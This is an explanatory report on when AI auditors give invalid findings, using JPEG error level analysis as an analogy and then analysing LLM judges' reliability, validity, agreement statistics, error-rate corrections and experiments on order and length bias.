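# Catching invalid methods when AI systems audit AI outputs

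## What it means for an audit method not to fit its input

AI systems now check much of what other AI systems produce. Language models grade the answers of other language models, automated tools label the internal parts of neural networks, software agents search models for hidden flaws, and image checkers decide whether a picture came from a camera or a generator. An AI auditor is any AI system or automated pipeline that issues a finding about another AI system or its output. Every auditor uses a method that assumes something about its input. When the input violates that assumption, the method usually still returns a confident answer, but the answer is meaningless. Photo analysts faced this problem well before there were language models to audit, and one of their simplest tools shows how it happens with numbers small enough to check by hand.

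### Error level analysis

Error level analysis (ELA) is a way to look for edited regions in a photograph. *A Picture's Worth* (Krawetz, 2008), a white paper for the Black Hat security conference, described the method. The analyst saves the picture again as a JPEG at a known quality, such as 95%, and computes the difference between the two versions. The output is a map that is bright where the resave changed the picture a lot and dark where it changed little. An untouched photograph has the same compression history everywhere, so similar surfaces should change by similar amounts. A region from another source has a different history and should stand out.

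The reason is how JPEG discards detail. A JPEG encoder divides the picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and converts the 64 brightness values in each square separately into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern of light and dark, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. The encoder then divides each coefficient by its step, a whole number, and rounds the result to the nearest integer. The decoder multiplies that integer by the step, so the decoded coefficient is always a multiple of its step. A larger step makes the file smaller and the picture coarser.

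In this example, one coefficient is 34 both in the background of a photograph and in a patch that a forger will paste into it. The camera saved the background at step 10. Since 34/10 is 3.4, which rounds to 3, the background value is now 30. The patch didn't go through that save, so its value is still 34. The forger pastes it in and saves the whole picture at step 7. In the background, 30/7 is about 4.3, which rounds to 4 and gives 28. In the patch, 34/7 is about 4.9, which rounds to 5 and gives 35. An analyst then runs ELA with a resave at step 15, which changes both values to 30. The background has changed by 2 and the patch by 5, so the patch stands out in the ELA result.

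| Stage | Background | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 34 | 34 |
| Camera save at step 10 | 30 | 34 |
| Forger's save of the whole picture at step 7 | 28 | 35 |
| ELA resave at step 15 | 30 (change of 2) | 30 (change of 5) |
| Alternative: platform resave at step 30 before any ELA | 30 | 30 |
| ELA resave of the platform copy at step 15 | 30 (no change) | 30 (no change) |

In the last two rows, the forger uploads the picture to a platform that resaves it at step 30 before the analyst gets it. Both 28/30 and 35/30 round to 1, so both regions come out at 30, and ELA changes neither. A different ELA setting would not help, because two equal numbers give equal results under any calculation. The pasted patch is still visible in the picture, but the map is the same as it would be for an unaltered picture.

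This is a simplified model. Real squares have 64 coefficients with different steps, the decoder rounds again when it turns coefficients back into pixels, pasted patches rarely line up with the grid, and platforms often shrink pictures as well. Some coefficients will also fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and keep a difference. Heavy recompression should therefore weaken the trace gradually, and it does. Mandala (2026), in *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis*, trained a classifier mainly on ELA maps made at seven quality levels and tested it on 12,614 authentic and tampered photographs from the standard CASIA v2.0 collection. The score was AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random tampered picture above a random authentic one, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.952 when Mandala first resaved every picture at quality 95, and 0.835 at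 quality 85.

On another collection, where the forgers had copied a region within the same picture, the AUC was 0.499. The copied region had the same compression history as its surroundings, so there was never a trace to find.

Krawetz had already reported a case of the same kind, using a photograph known to be fake. It circulated shortly after September 11, 2001, and showed a tourist on the roof of the World Trade Center with an airliner heading for the building. ELA picked out the date stamp, the stripe on the nose of the aircraft and some small changes to the tourist, but not the aircraft as a whole, because repeated resaving had hidden it.

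### What the tool's own makers tell users

Krawetz's company runs FotoForensics, a free website that offers ELA. FotoForensics' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these limits plainly, with Facebook as the standard example. Facebook removes a picture's original metadata (the record of camera, date and software inside the file) and saves the picture again at low quality. The ELA map of such a copy is typically dark, with large coloured rectangles. These features reflect what Facebook did to the file, and the map may show nothing else even if someone had altered the picture.

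Apple's Mobile Safari browser causes the same problem earlier, during upload, by stripping a picture's metadata and recompressing the image. An analysis would then describe the browser's resave and reveal almost nothing about the original. FotoForensics therefore supports links from Mobile Safari but rejects file uploads, because its method cannot handle them.

Audit methods can also raise false alarms. FotoForensics warns that any single algorithm can produce noise that a user then reads as forgery, and it advises users to confirm a result by other means. Its *Tutorial* on error level analysis (ELA) names some causes that involve no intent to deceive. Shrinking a picture for the web can brighten its high-contrast edges under ELA, and merely saving it in Photoshop sharpens edges and textures, which has the same effect.

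People often send in screenshots of photographs for checking. A browser scales a photograph to fit the window, which recomputes every pixel, and may also adjust the colours. The screenshot saves the displayed result as a new file, with its own compression history instead of the photograph's. According to FotoForensics' *Tutorial* on common analysis mistakes, examining a screenshot is likely to reveal the capture software and properties of the screen, but unlikely to reveal alterations in the source picture. The European Broadcasting Union's *Unmasking image manipulation with EXIF data & ELA* likewise advises investigators to save the original image file rather than take a screenshot.

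### Question, method, assumption, input

Four things are in play in all these cases. There is a question (did someone paste something into this picture?), a method (resave and compare), an assumption (regions of different origin have different compression histories, and the difference has survived) and an input (this particular file). The terms that follow rest on these four parts:

- A method assumption is a condition that the input must meet for a method's result to carry information about the question asked.
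- An out-of-scope input is an input that breaks a method assumption.
- Methodological invalidity is the state of a finding whose method does not fit its input, whether or not the finding happens to be true.

The list has to include the question because one method applied to one file can answer one question well and another not at all. A black ELA map is good evidence that a picture is of low quality, has been resaved many times and is not a camera original, but it is no evidence about pasting. ELA will likewise find nothing unusual in a photograph of a forged document, because the photograph itself is real. The problem is sharper with pictures made entirely by AI. Mandala points out that a fully synthetic image with no mixed compression history lacks the traces that ELA-based features detect. Its map may be perfectly even, and correctly so, without showing whether a camera took the picture.

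### Wrong findings and invalid ones

A wrong finding is not necessarily an invalid one. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pictures in a collection have a pasted region, and that on camera originals an analyst using ELA flags 80% of the edited pictures and 10% of the others. The analyst would make 80 correct flags and 90 false ones. Although more than half of the flags are wrong, each is still informative, because it raises the chance of an edit from 10% to about 47%.

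If a platform flattens the whole collection before the analyst sees it, so that edited and unedited pictures give the same maps, the analyst will flag both groups at the same rate. The chance that a picture was edited is then 10% whether the analyst flags it or passes it. A result R carries information about an edit only if P(R | edited) differs from P(R | unedited), and here the two are equal. An analyst who passes every picture in the flattened collection will still be right nine times out of ten, but even the correct findings are invalid. A high rate of correct findings therefore doesn't prove that the method fits its input.

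The dispute over Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 shows how hard it is to separate the two in practice. In July 2014, days after a missile destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine, the Russian Ministry of Defence published satellite pictures that purported to show the positions of Ukrainian missile launchers. The investigative group Bellingcat examined two of them, and its *Forensic analysis of satellite images* (2015) stated that the work "clearly and undoubtedly demonstrates" that the dates were false. The analysis relied partly on an error level analysis (ELA) map from FotoForensics. But the files were poor-quality presentation slides with labels and boxes added, and critics objected that the tool was too simple to support such a conclusion.

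Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016) then ran the slides through Tungstène, a professional forensic suite. On a slide with suspicious clouds, the filters for quantisation, compression and noise all highlighted the same three regions, and the team concluded that someone had almost certainly altered or added one of the clouds. Another filter's output was grey, which they took to mean that the filter was not working on this file. Krawetz was not persuaded. He called the new report "outright fraud", according to *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report* (Parry, 2016), which appeared in an outlet that was itself partisan on the matter.

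The agreement between filters adds some support to the ELA result, but less than it may seem, because every filter was applied to the same degraded slide and at least two of them respond to compression. If the critics are right about the slides, the original ELA finding is invalid, but that doesn't show that the dates were genuine. The German broadcaster DW reported that Bellingcat also compared one of the pictures with historical Google Earth images and dated it to between 1 and 18 June 2014, about a month before the crash. That argument depends on what the ground looked like, so it would stand even if every ELA map in the report were worthless.

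### A noisy auditor and one that measures something else

Reliability is how far an auditor gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. Validity is how far its result depends on the property that it is supposed to measure. One can write an auditor's score as

X = aT + B + E

where T is the property in question, B is whatever else systematically moves the score, and E is random noise. A noisy auditor has a large E. The cure is repetition: the average of n independent runs has only 1/n of the noise variance. Repetition does nothing for an auditor whose a is close to zero. The average of a thousand runs will then be a very precise estimate of B.

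Error level analysis (ELA) of a Facebook copy of a photo can be reliable without being valid. FotoForensics fixes its JPEG library, resave quality (75%) and brightness setting, so the same file gives the same map every time. That map may still be worthless for showing whether something was pasted into the image. Validity depends on the input, so the same auditor can have high validity on camera originals and none on platform copies.

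Mandala's study contains an even clearer example. In CASIA v2.0, 60% of the tampered pictures are TIFF files, and none of the authentic ones are. A detector that only checks whether a file is a TIFF reaches an AUC of 0.80 on the full collection, and one that uses several pieces of file information, such as dimensions and file size, reaches 0.92. Ordinary ELA at a single quality of 75 scores 0.81 on the part of the collection that is all JPEG. A buyer could not tell from the scores of 0.80 and 0.81 which program responds to compression history and which responds to how the collection was put together. To check whether the full classifier depended on the file format, Mandala removed the TIFF files and tested it again. It still scored 0.990, which is good evidence that it did not.

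### The AI auditors and what they assume

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score, compare or classify outputs. Relying on its verdicts assumes that it can tell a better answer from one that is merely longer or more confident.

Automated interpretability uses a language model to describe what the internal parts of another model respond to. These parts are often features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a model's internal activations using only a few active features at a time. The method relies on the assumption that a description that scores well reflects something the model has learned, and would score lower on a network with random weights.

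An auditing agent is an AI agent that uses tools to investigate a model over many steps and reports what it finds. Developers test these agents on models with planted flaws, and anyone who relies on the test assumes that natural flaws leave similar traces.

An evaluation pipeline is the chain of task, environment, agent, log, grader and summary score that produces a test result. Interpreting the score as a measure of the agent's ability assumes that every part of the chain worked and that no task failed because of, say, a missing file.

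AI image checkers decide whether a picture is authentic, edited or generated. General-purpose models are still weak at this task, and the best of six averaged 78.8% on single images in *Beyond Generation* (2026). Relying on a checker's verdict assumes that the picture's generator and later processing resemble those on which the checker was shown to work.

Some of the newest image checkers run older forensic tools and inherit their assumptions. *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can run twelve forensic tools before giving its verdict, including a relative of ELA that compares several compression qualities. *ForgeryVCR* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to call ELA itself, along with a noise filter, a frequency transform and a zoom. Across eight test collections, its accuracy was 0.826 with the tools and 0.756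 without them. But its training reward recognises only two labels, real and fake, and credits a tool call when it accompanies a correct verdict on a real picture or an accurate location for a forgery. A correct verdict of "real" therefore earns the same credit whether the ELA map was informative or contained no surviving history. By contrast, a human analyst at FotoForensics may answer "inconclusive", and a few forensic methods can automatically return "unsolved".

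Wang and colleagues also had a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, judge the written reasoning of a variant of their checker, including how accurately it described the forensic maps. The judge flagged 9,881 of 25,588 samples as hallucinated. That count is reliable only if the judge can read such maps. Wang and colleagues argue that models of this type have trouble with raw forensic output, which is why they recolour the maps and train their own checker to use them. Recolouring may be enough for a judge without that training, but the number of flagged samples doesn't show whether it is.

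## What theory says agreement and consistency can prove

People who rely on an AI auditor rarely know the right answer for each input, but they can check whether the auditor repeats its own verdicts and agrees with other raters. These checks measure reliability, which even an invalid method can have. For example, error level analysis of a Facebook copy of an image would pass a repeatability check perfectly. Several recent papers on LLM judges have worked out what such checks can and cannot establish about validity.

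### Two conditions for a valid judge

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid judge by how its verdicts respond to edits. For example, a judge might decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose the evidence comes from one river basin, and the claim is that a method may improve performance in "this basin". Reordering the clauses doesn't change the claim's meaning, so the verdict should stay the same. Changing "this basin" to "all basins" makes the claim go further than the evidence, so the verdict should change even though the edit is small.

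Edits therefore fall into two groups, those that preserve the correct verdict and those that change it. The grouping depends on the criterion. A more formal wording preserves the correct verdict if the judge is checking evidence, but may change it if the judge is grading tone. If J(x) is the verdict on an item x, and Tx is the item after an edit T, then

S = P(J(x) = J(Tx)) over edits that preserve the correct verdict

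R = P(J(x) ≠ J(Tx)) over edits that change it

Chen and colleagues call S invariance and R construct sensitivity. A valid judge has S = 1 and R = 1.

Neither number limits the other. One can prove this by constructing a judge with two separate rules. After a preserving edit, it repeats its original verdict with probability s and otherwise switches. After a changing edit, it switches with probability r and otherwise repeats its original verdict. No edited item falls under both rules, so s and r can be set independently to any values between 0 and 1. A judge can therefore pass every invariance test and still have any value of R. The construction is artificial, since the judge would have to recognise which kind of edit it was facing, but it is enough to prove that neither number limits the other.

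A judge can get a perfect score on one of the two tests without responding to the property in question. A judge that passes everything has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that switches its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Real judges tend to be closer to the first kind. The seven that Chen and colleagues measured averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319.

A plain average of S and R gives both extreme judges 0.5 and hides which way a judge fails. A judge with S = 0.95 and R = 0.35 misses most real changes, and one with S = 0.35 and R = 0.95 reacts to most irrelevant ones, but both average 0.65. Weighting doesn't help much. With a weight of 0.8 on S, the constant judge scores 0.8, so a pass mark of 0.75 would admit a judge that never reads its input.

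The argument does not rule out all single-number scores. S + R − 1 would expose the constant judge, because it is zero for any judge that switches equally often after both kinds of edit, including judges that always or never switch. But it gives the same score to the two judges that average 0.65, so Chen and colleagues report both S and R. They treat R as uninterpretable when S is too low.

Comparing judges on R alone is also risky when they produce graded scores, because whoever sets the cutoff between verdicts can trade S for R. For example, one judge might reach R = 0.9 at a cutoff where S is only 0.1. A second judge might have a slightly higher S at every level of R, but run at a cutoff where R is 0.1. The second judge is better despite its lower reported R, so a fair comparison measures R at the same S for both.

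When there are only two possible verdicts, the definition doesn't distinguish a judge that is always wrong from one that is always right. Both keep their verdict after every preserving edit and switch it after every changing edit, so both score S = R = 1. The wrong judge's verdicts still carry full information about the property, but it takes a few known answers to tell that they need reversing.

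### What agreement between judges rules out

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that the raters' label frequencies would produce by themselves. The correction matters, because simple percentage agreement overstates how well judges discriminate, as a large audit cited by Chen and colleagues found. With p_o for the observed share of agreements and p_e for the share expected by chance,

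κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose that two judges each grade the same 100 answers:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose two judges each pass 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 90. Their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. Two judges who each passed 90% of answers at random would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.82. Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), is then 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. If each judge had passed half the answers and they had still agreed on 90, p_e would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

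Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared bias. If two judges both pass every answer longer than 200 words and fail the rest, their kappa is 1 however many of the long answers are wrong. In the notation X = aT + B + E, a shared bias B raises agreement just as a shared response to T does.

Kappa can mislead even when one of the two "raters" is a set of correct labels. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that kappa measures consistency between two sources of labels and can fall sharply when one class is rare. For example, a judge might flag 90% of faulty answers (its sensitivity, which is a different quantity from R) and leave 90% of sound answers unflagged (its specificity). If half of 1,000 answers are faulty, its kappa against the correct labels is 0.80. If only 20 are faulty, it flags 18 of those and 98 of the others, and kappa falls to 0.24,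 although the judge is no worse at recognising either kind of answer.

Collot and colleagues recommend Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, and in this example it stays at 0.8. If the judge's error rates are the same for two models, the measured difference between their rates of faulty answers is the true difference multiplied by J. If one model produces 10 percentage points more faulty answers than the other, a judge with J = 0.8 will show a gap of 8 points. A single number can therefore be enough to describe the judge for this narrow purpose.

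Disagreement can prove more than agreement. Suppose two judges give pass or fail verdicts on ten answers and disagree on four. Exactly one of them is wrong each time, so even without the answer key we know that they made at least four errors between them and that their average accuracy is at most 80%. If they agree on all ten, they may both be right every time or both wrong every time. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) bases a general method on this asymmetry in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*. The method searches the possible answer keys and raises an alarm if none would let every judge meet a chosen minimum accuracy. The alarm doesn't identify the judge at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) also acknowledges in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that logical consistency can't reveal errors when every judge shares the same mistaken answer key.

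### Reliability figures that describe the test

Classical test theory is the body of statistics that exam designers use to estimate how consistent test scores are. Some of its measures need only one run of a judge and no correct labels, so they appeal to people who evaluate LLM judges. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how readers can mistake three of these measures for properties of the judge.

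Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten possible points. Zhu chose which points went into each answer, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the judge, then marked each point as present or absent. It produced usable output for 180 answers and got 4.72% of those verdicts wrong. Zhu computed each statistic twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the correct ones.

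The Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20) measures how far the points on a checklist rise and fall together across answers:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j)/s²)

Here K is the number of points, p_j is the share of answers marked as containing point j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula has no term for the judge. The coefficient was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones, so anyone who reported 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have reported the same figure for a perfect marker. The match is partly luck. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but this judge's errors came in clusters, which raised it again. The choice of answers affects the coefficient far more. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

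The other two statistics are easy to mistake for the probability that a pass or fail decision is correct. The dependability index is a ratio of average squared distances from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten points as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often the result on these ten would match the result on the whole pool. That estimate might be useful to an exam board, but it doesn't measure whether a judge marked these ten points correctly, which is what someone auditing the judge wants to know.

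| Pass mark (points out of 10) | Judge's decisions that were correct | Dependability index, judge | Dependability index, perfect marker | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, perfect marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

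At pass marks of 4 and 5, the imperfect judge scores better than the perfect marker on both statistics. The judge's two error rates did describe its performance, but computing them required the correct verdicts. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

These figures come from one judge and a small set of questions, so they would differ elsewhere. The underlying problem would remain with any single judge working under a single instruction, because without variation the judge's contribution can't be isolated. Zhu suggests obtaining correct labels or varying the instruction. Varying the instruction shows only how much the verdicts depend on its wording.

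### What users of LLM judges assume

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, found four recurring assumptions in how researchers justify using LLM judges. One is that a judge can stand in for human judgment. The usual evidence is a correlation with human scores, which supports the assumption only if the human scores measure the right thing and the judge is doing the same task. Researchers sometimes treat this condition loosely, as they have with SummEval, a standard collection of rated summaries. Its annotators compared five summaries at a time on a scale of 1 to 5. Later studies asked LLM judges to score summaries one at a time, some on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and defined "fluency" in different ways.

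LLM judges often use a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt, and they fail to separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Their written explanations may sound plausible without reflecting how they reached the verdict. These problems cast doubt on another assumption researchers make, that LLMs are capable evaluators.

The remaining assumptions are that LLM judges can scale and that they are cheap. On scale, Chehbouni and colleagues worry about developers who use closely related models to generate training data and to judge the result, since judges tend to favour output from their own model family. They also argue that the price per verdict leaves out effects on human annotators, the environment and groups a judge may be biased against.

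In this report's terms, human-likeness and competence are method assumptions, but cost is not, because an expensive judge can still be valid. Scale threatens a finding only when it introduces a problem such as a family resemblance between judge and model. The position paper draws on a selective reading of the literature, so it shows where validity can fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

### Correcting for known error rates

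If an auditor's sensitivity and specificity are known, its mistakes need not spoil an estimate of the overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. The flagged cases are a mixture of true cases and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

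Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. It must not be zero, because an auditor with J = 0 flags cases and non-cases at the same rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states this requirement.

For example, if an auditor with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 flags 20% of a batch of answers as faulty, the estimated true fault rate is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. In a batch of 800, 100 answers would be faulty and 700 sound. The auditor would flag 90 of the faulty answers and 70 of the sound ones, for a total of 160, or 20% of the batch.

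The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the true rate of faulty answers changes. Suppose the error rates come from a calibration set of answers with known labels, half of them faulty. The auditor also flagged half of that set, so its average error there seemed to be zero. A simpler correction that just adds this average error would leave the estimate for the new batch at 20%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the right answer, 12.5%, because it uses the error rates within each class.

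### When the error rates change

Lee and colleagues describe their estimator as unbiased under distribution shift, when the calibration data differ from the test data. Their proof assumes that P(verdict | correct label) is the same in both. They defend this assumption by arguing that evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompt for both. However, the same judge can make different errors on different material.

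Suppose that specificity falls to 0.8 on the new batch, perhaps because the answers use an unfamiliar format, and that none of the 800 answers is faulty. The auditor wrongly flags 20% of them, which is 160 answers. The formula still contains the old specificity of 0.9, so it still returns 12.5%. Other combinations produce the same count:

| Sensitivity on new batch | Specificity on new batch | Faulty answers (of 800) | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged rate | Formula's estimate | True rate |
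|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 20% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 20% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 200 | 100 | 60 | 20% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 400 | 80 | 80 | 20% | 12.5% | 50% |

In the last row J is zero, and any number of faulty answers would give the same 160 flags.

A confidence interval doesn't help either. With 10,000 new answers and a calibration set of 500 faulty and 500 sound ones, the standard variance formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 9.4% to 15.6%. If the true rate is zero, this interval excludes it, and more data of the same kinds would only narrow it around the wrong value.

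Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the error. If Δ stands for the new value minus the calibrated one, and J comes from the calibration set, then for large samples

bias = (true rate × Δsensitivity − (1 − true rate) × Δspecificity) / J

In the example, this is 0.1/0.8, which accounts for the full 12.5-point error. With a weaker auditor that had a J of 0.2, the same drop in specificity would produce a 50-point error.

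Fiedler also found a real case. The judge, Mistral Large, assessed two models' reasoning on biology questions, with a correct answer as the positive class. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's uncorrected scores put it about 13 points behind. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores using the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers, as an evaluator might do to save on labelling. This made the comparison worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

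Fiedler could detect the problem because both models had labels, which showed that J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats these comparisons as warning signs, not as proof that a correction is safe. They would also fail to detect a change between a model's calibration answers and its later ones.

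Flag rates sometimes expose a bad calibration. If the auditor with assumed error rates of 10% flags only 5% of a large batch, the formula returns −6.25%, which is impossible, so at least one assumed rate must be wrong, just as at least one of two judges must be wrong when they contradict each other. But any flag rate between 10% and 90% gives a possible answer, and the total then does not reveal a bad calibration.

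Looking at the new inputs as well as the flags doesn't remove the difficulty. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy on new unlabelled data without assumptions about the classifier or the kind of shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a related proof for prediction sets, which are lists of candidate labels meant to contain the right one with a stated probability. The argument uses two worlds with exactly the same inputs but different correct labels. Any procedure that never sees a label behaves identically in both, so it can't be right about both, however many inputs it collects.

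These results don't rule out methods that assume a link between the old data and the new. For instance, one might assume that only the share of faulty answers has changed, and that faulty and sound answers each look the same as before. The unlabelled data can't establish that such an assumption is true, so support for it has to come from correct labels on some of the new inputs or from independent reasons to think that the error rates carry over.

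None of these proofs shows how often error rates change in practice, or by how much. Lee and colleagues tested their correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and it reduced the bias for all six models they studied. But they drew the calibration and test answers at random from the same pool, which made the judge's error rates equal in both, apart from sampling noise. The test therefore couldn't show how often the assumption fails when people reuse a calibration on new material.

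## Controlled experiments on AI judges

In theory, an LLM judge can give the same verdict every time and agree well with people while measuring the wrong thing. Only experiments can show how often real judges do this. The most informative experiments make one controlled change, such as swapping the order of two answers or adding one word to a claim, and check whether the verdict responds as it should.

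### Answer order and answer length

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The judges compared pairs of answers from three public collections. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons of chat answers, for which human experts had voted for one answer or a tie. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs of an objectively correct and an incorrect answer, in areas such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

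Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a test–retest score of 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 is perfect. Yet when the two answers swapped places, it changed 18.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test–retest score of 0.988 and changed 12.2% and 21.9% of its verdicts, respectively. Repeatability was high partly because Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word each time. A judge that favours one position will therefore usually favour it again on the next run.

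Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much less sensitive to order, changing fewer than 4% of their verdicts on either collection.

Norman and colleagues also report a position-bias score, defined as the distance between one half and the first answer's share of wins. If every pair appears in both orders and there are no ties, this score can't exceed half the share of changed verdicts. But Qwen 3 8B's score is 0.192, about as large as its whole share of changed verdicts. Ties or a different scaling may explain the mismatch. The share of changed verdicts is the safer figure, and a judge that reverses more than a third of its verdicts on correctness when the answers swap places is unfit for that task.

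Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger judges depend less on the order of the two answers they compare. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading pairs, Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the order was swapped, while the larger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. Across eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and the share of changed verdicts was −0.957.

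Length bias is harder to assess. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and for every one the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, far smaller than the effects reported in 2023. However, longer answers may also differ in quality, and a raw correlation can't separate that effect from a preference for length, so the two could cancel out. Yang and colleagues tested length directly by adding the same innocuous padding to answers. Their verbosity-bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Length bias has probably fallen, but the near-zero correlations don't prove that it has disappeared.

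### How much agreement with people shows

Norman and colleagues' main result is a gap between raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human votes 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511. Every judge had a gap of 33.8 to 41.3 points, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement.

Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between the raw agreement of 0.849 and the kappa of 0.511. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because there are three possible labels. At that rate, raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667, or 0.77. The reported raw agreement and kappa probably cover different items. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that the human expert called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. With ties included, a kappa of 0.511 implies raw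 agreement of about 67%.

Restoring the ties therefore lowers agreement from 84.9% to about 67.4%, a drop of 17.5 points, and correcting for chance lowers it by another 16.3 points. The split is similar if the chance correction is applied first. Without ties only two labels remain, so chance agreement is about one half and kappa would be 0.70. The chance correction then accounts for 15 points and the ties for 19. In either order, roughly half of the headline gap comes from the treatment of ties.

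RewardBench supports this reading because its pairs always have a preferred answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement there was 0.956, which gives a kappa of 0.91 if chance agreement is one half. The reported kappa was 0.898. With two equally common labels, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, so the gap between raw agreement and kappa shrinks as agreement rises. The size of that gap on a given collection is weak evidence of whether the judge is valid.

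A moderate kappa can also reflect disagreement among people. Yang and colleagues compared judges with human annotators on two datasets. On PandaLM, a set of general questions, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753, below the human ceiling of 0.920. On a set of technical support answers, the best judge had a kappa of 0.620, slightly above the human ceiling of 0.562.

Another weakness of the human labels is that surface features can partly predict them. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that saw only surface features of two answers, such as length, punctuation and short character sequences. Guessing would match 50% of the labels. The best predictor matched 54.7% on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both RewardBench and its successor, and 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. Chen and colleagues say this range of 55% to 67% covers five label sets, but the fifth contains ratings of single answers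 and has no paired result.

RewardBench's design was meant to stop judges from succeeding by choosing the longer answer, but the released data contains the opposite cue. The preferred answer is the shorter one in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the shorter answer would beat chance.

These results don't show that judges rely on surface features, because a predictor trained on a set of labels can exploit quirks in those labels that an untrained judge may not. But they make the near-zero length correlations harder to interpret. If a judge matches 85% of the MT-Bench votes, a surface predictor matches 67%, and their errors are unrelated, the two will agree on about 62% of pairs. Judges' verdicts on MT-Bench therefore probably correlate with some surface features, whether or not length is one of them.

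### Edits that should change the verdict

A more direct test of validity is to change the property the judge is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues ran such a test on seven judges, which averaged S = 0.945 on harmless edits and R = 0.319 on real changes.

The real changes made scientific claims go further than their evidence. A language model wrote each edit, and a model from a different family checked that it had altered only the intended feature. Three people then read each pair, without knowing which version was the original, and decided whether either claim went further than its evidence. Of 478 edited pairs, 246 remained as real changes and 96 as harmless ones. The AI judges graded each claim on a scale, and Chen and colleagues set a cutoff for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or above.

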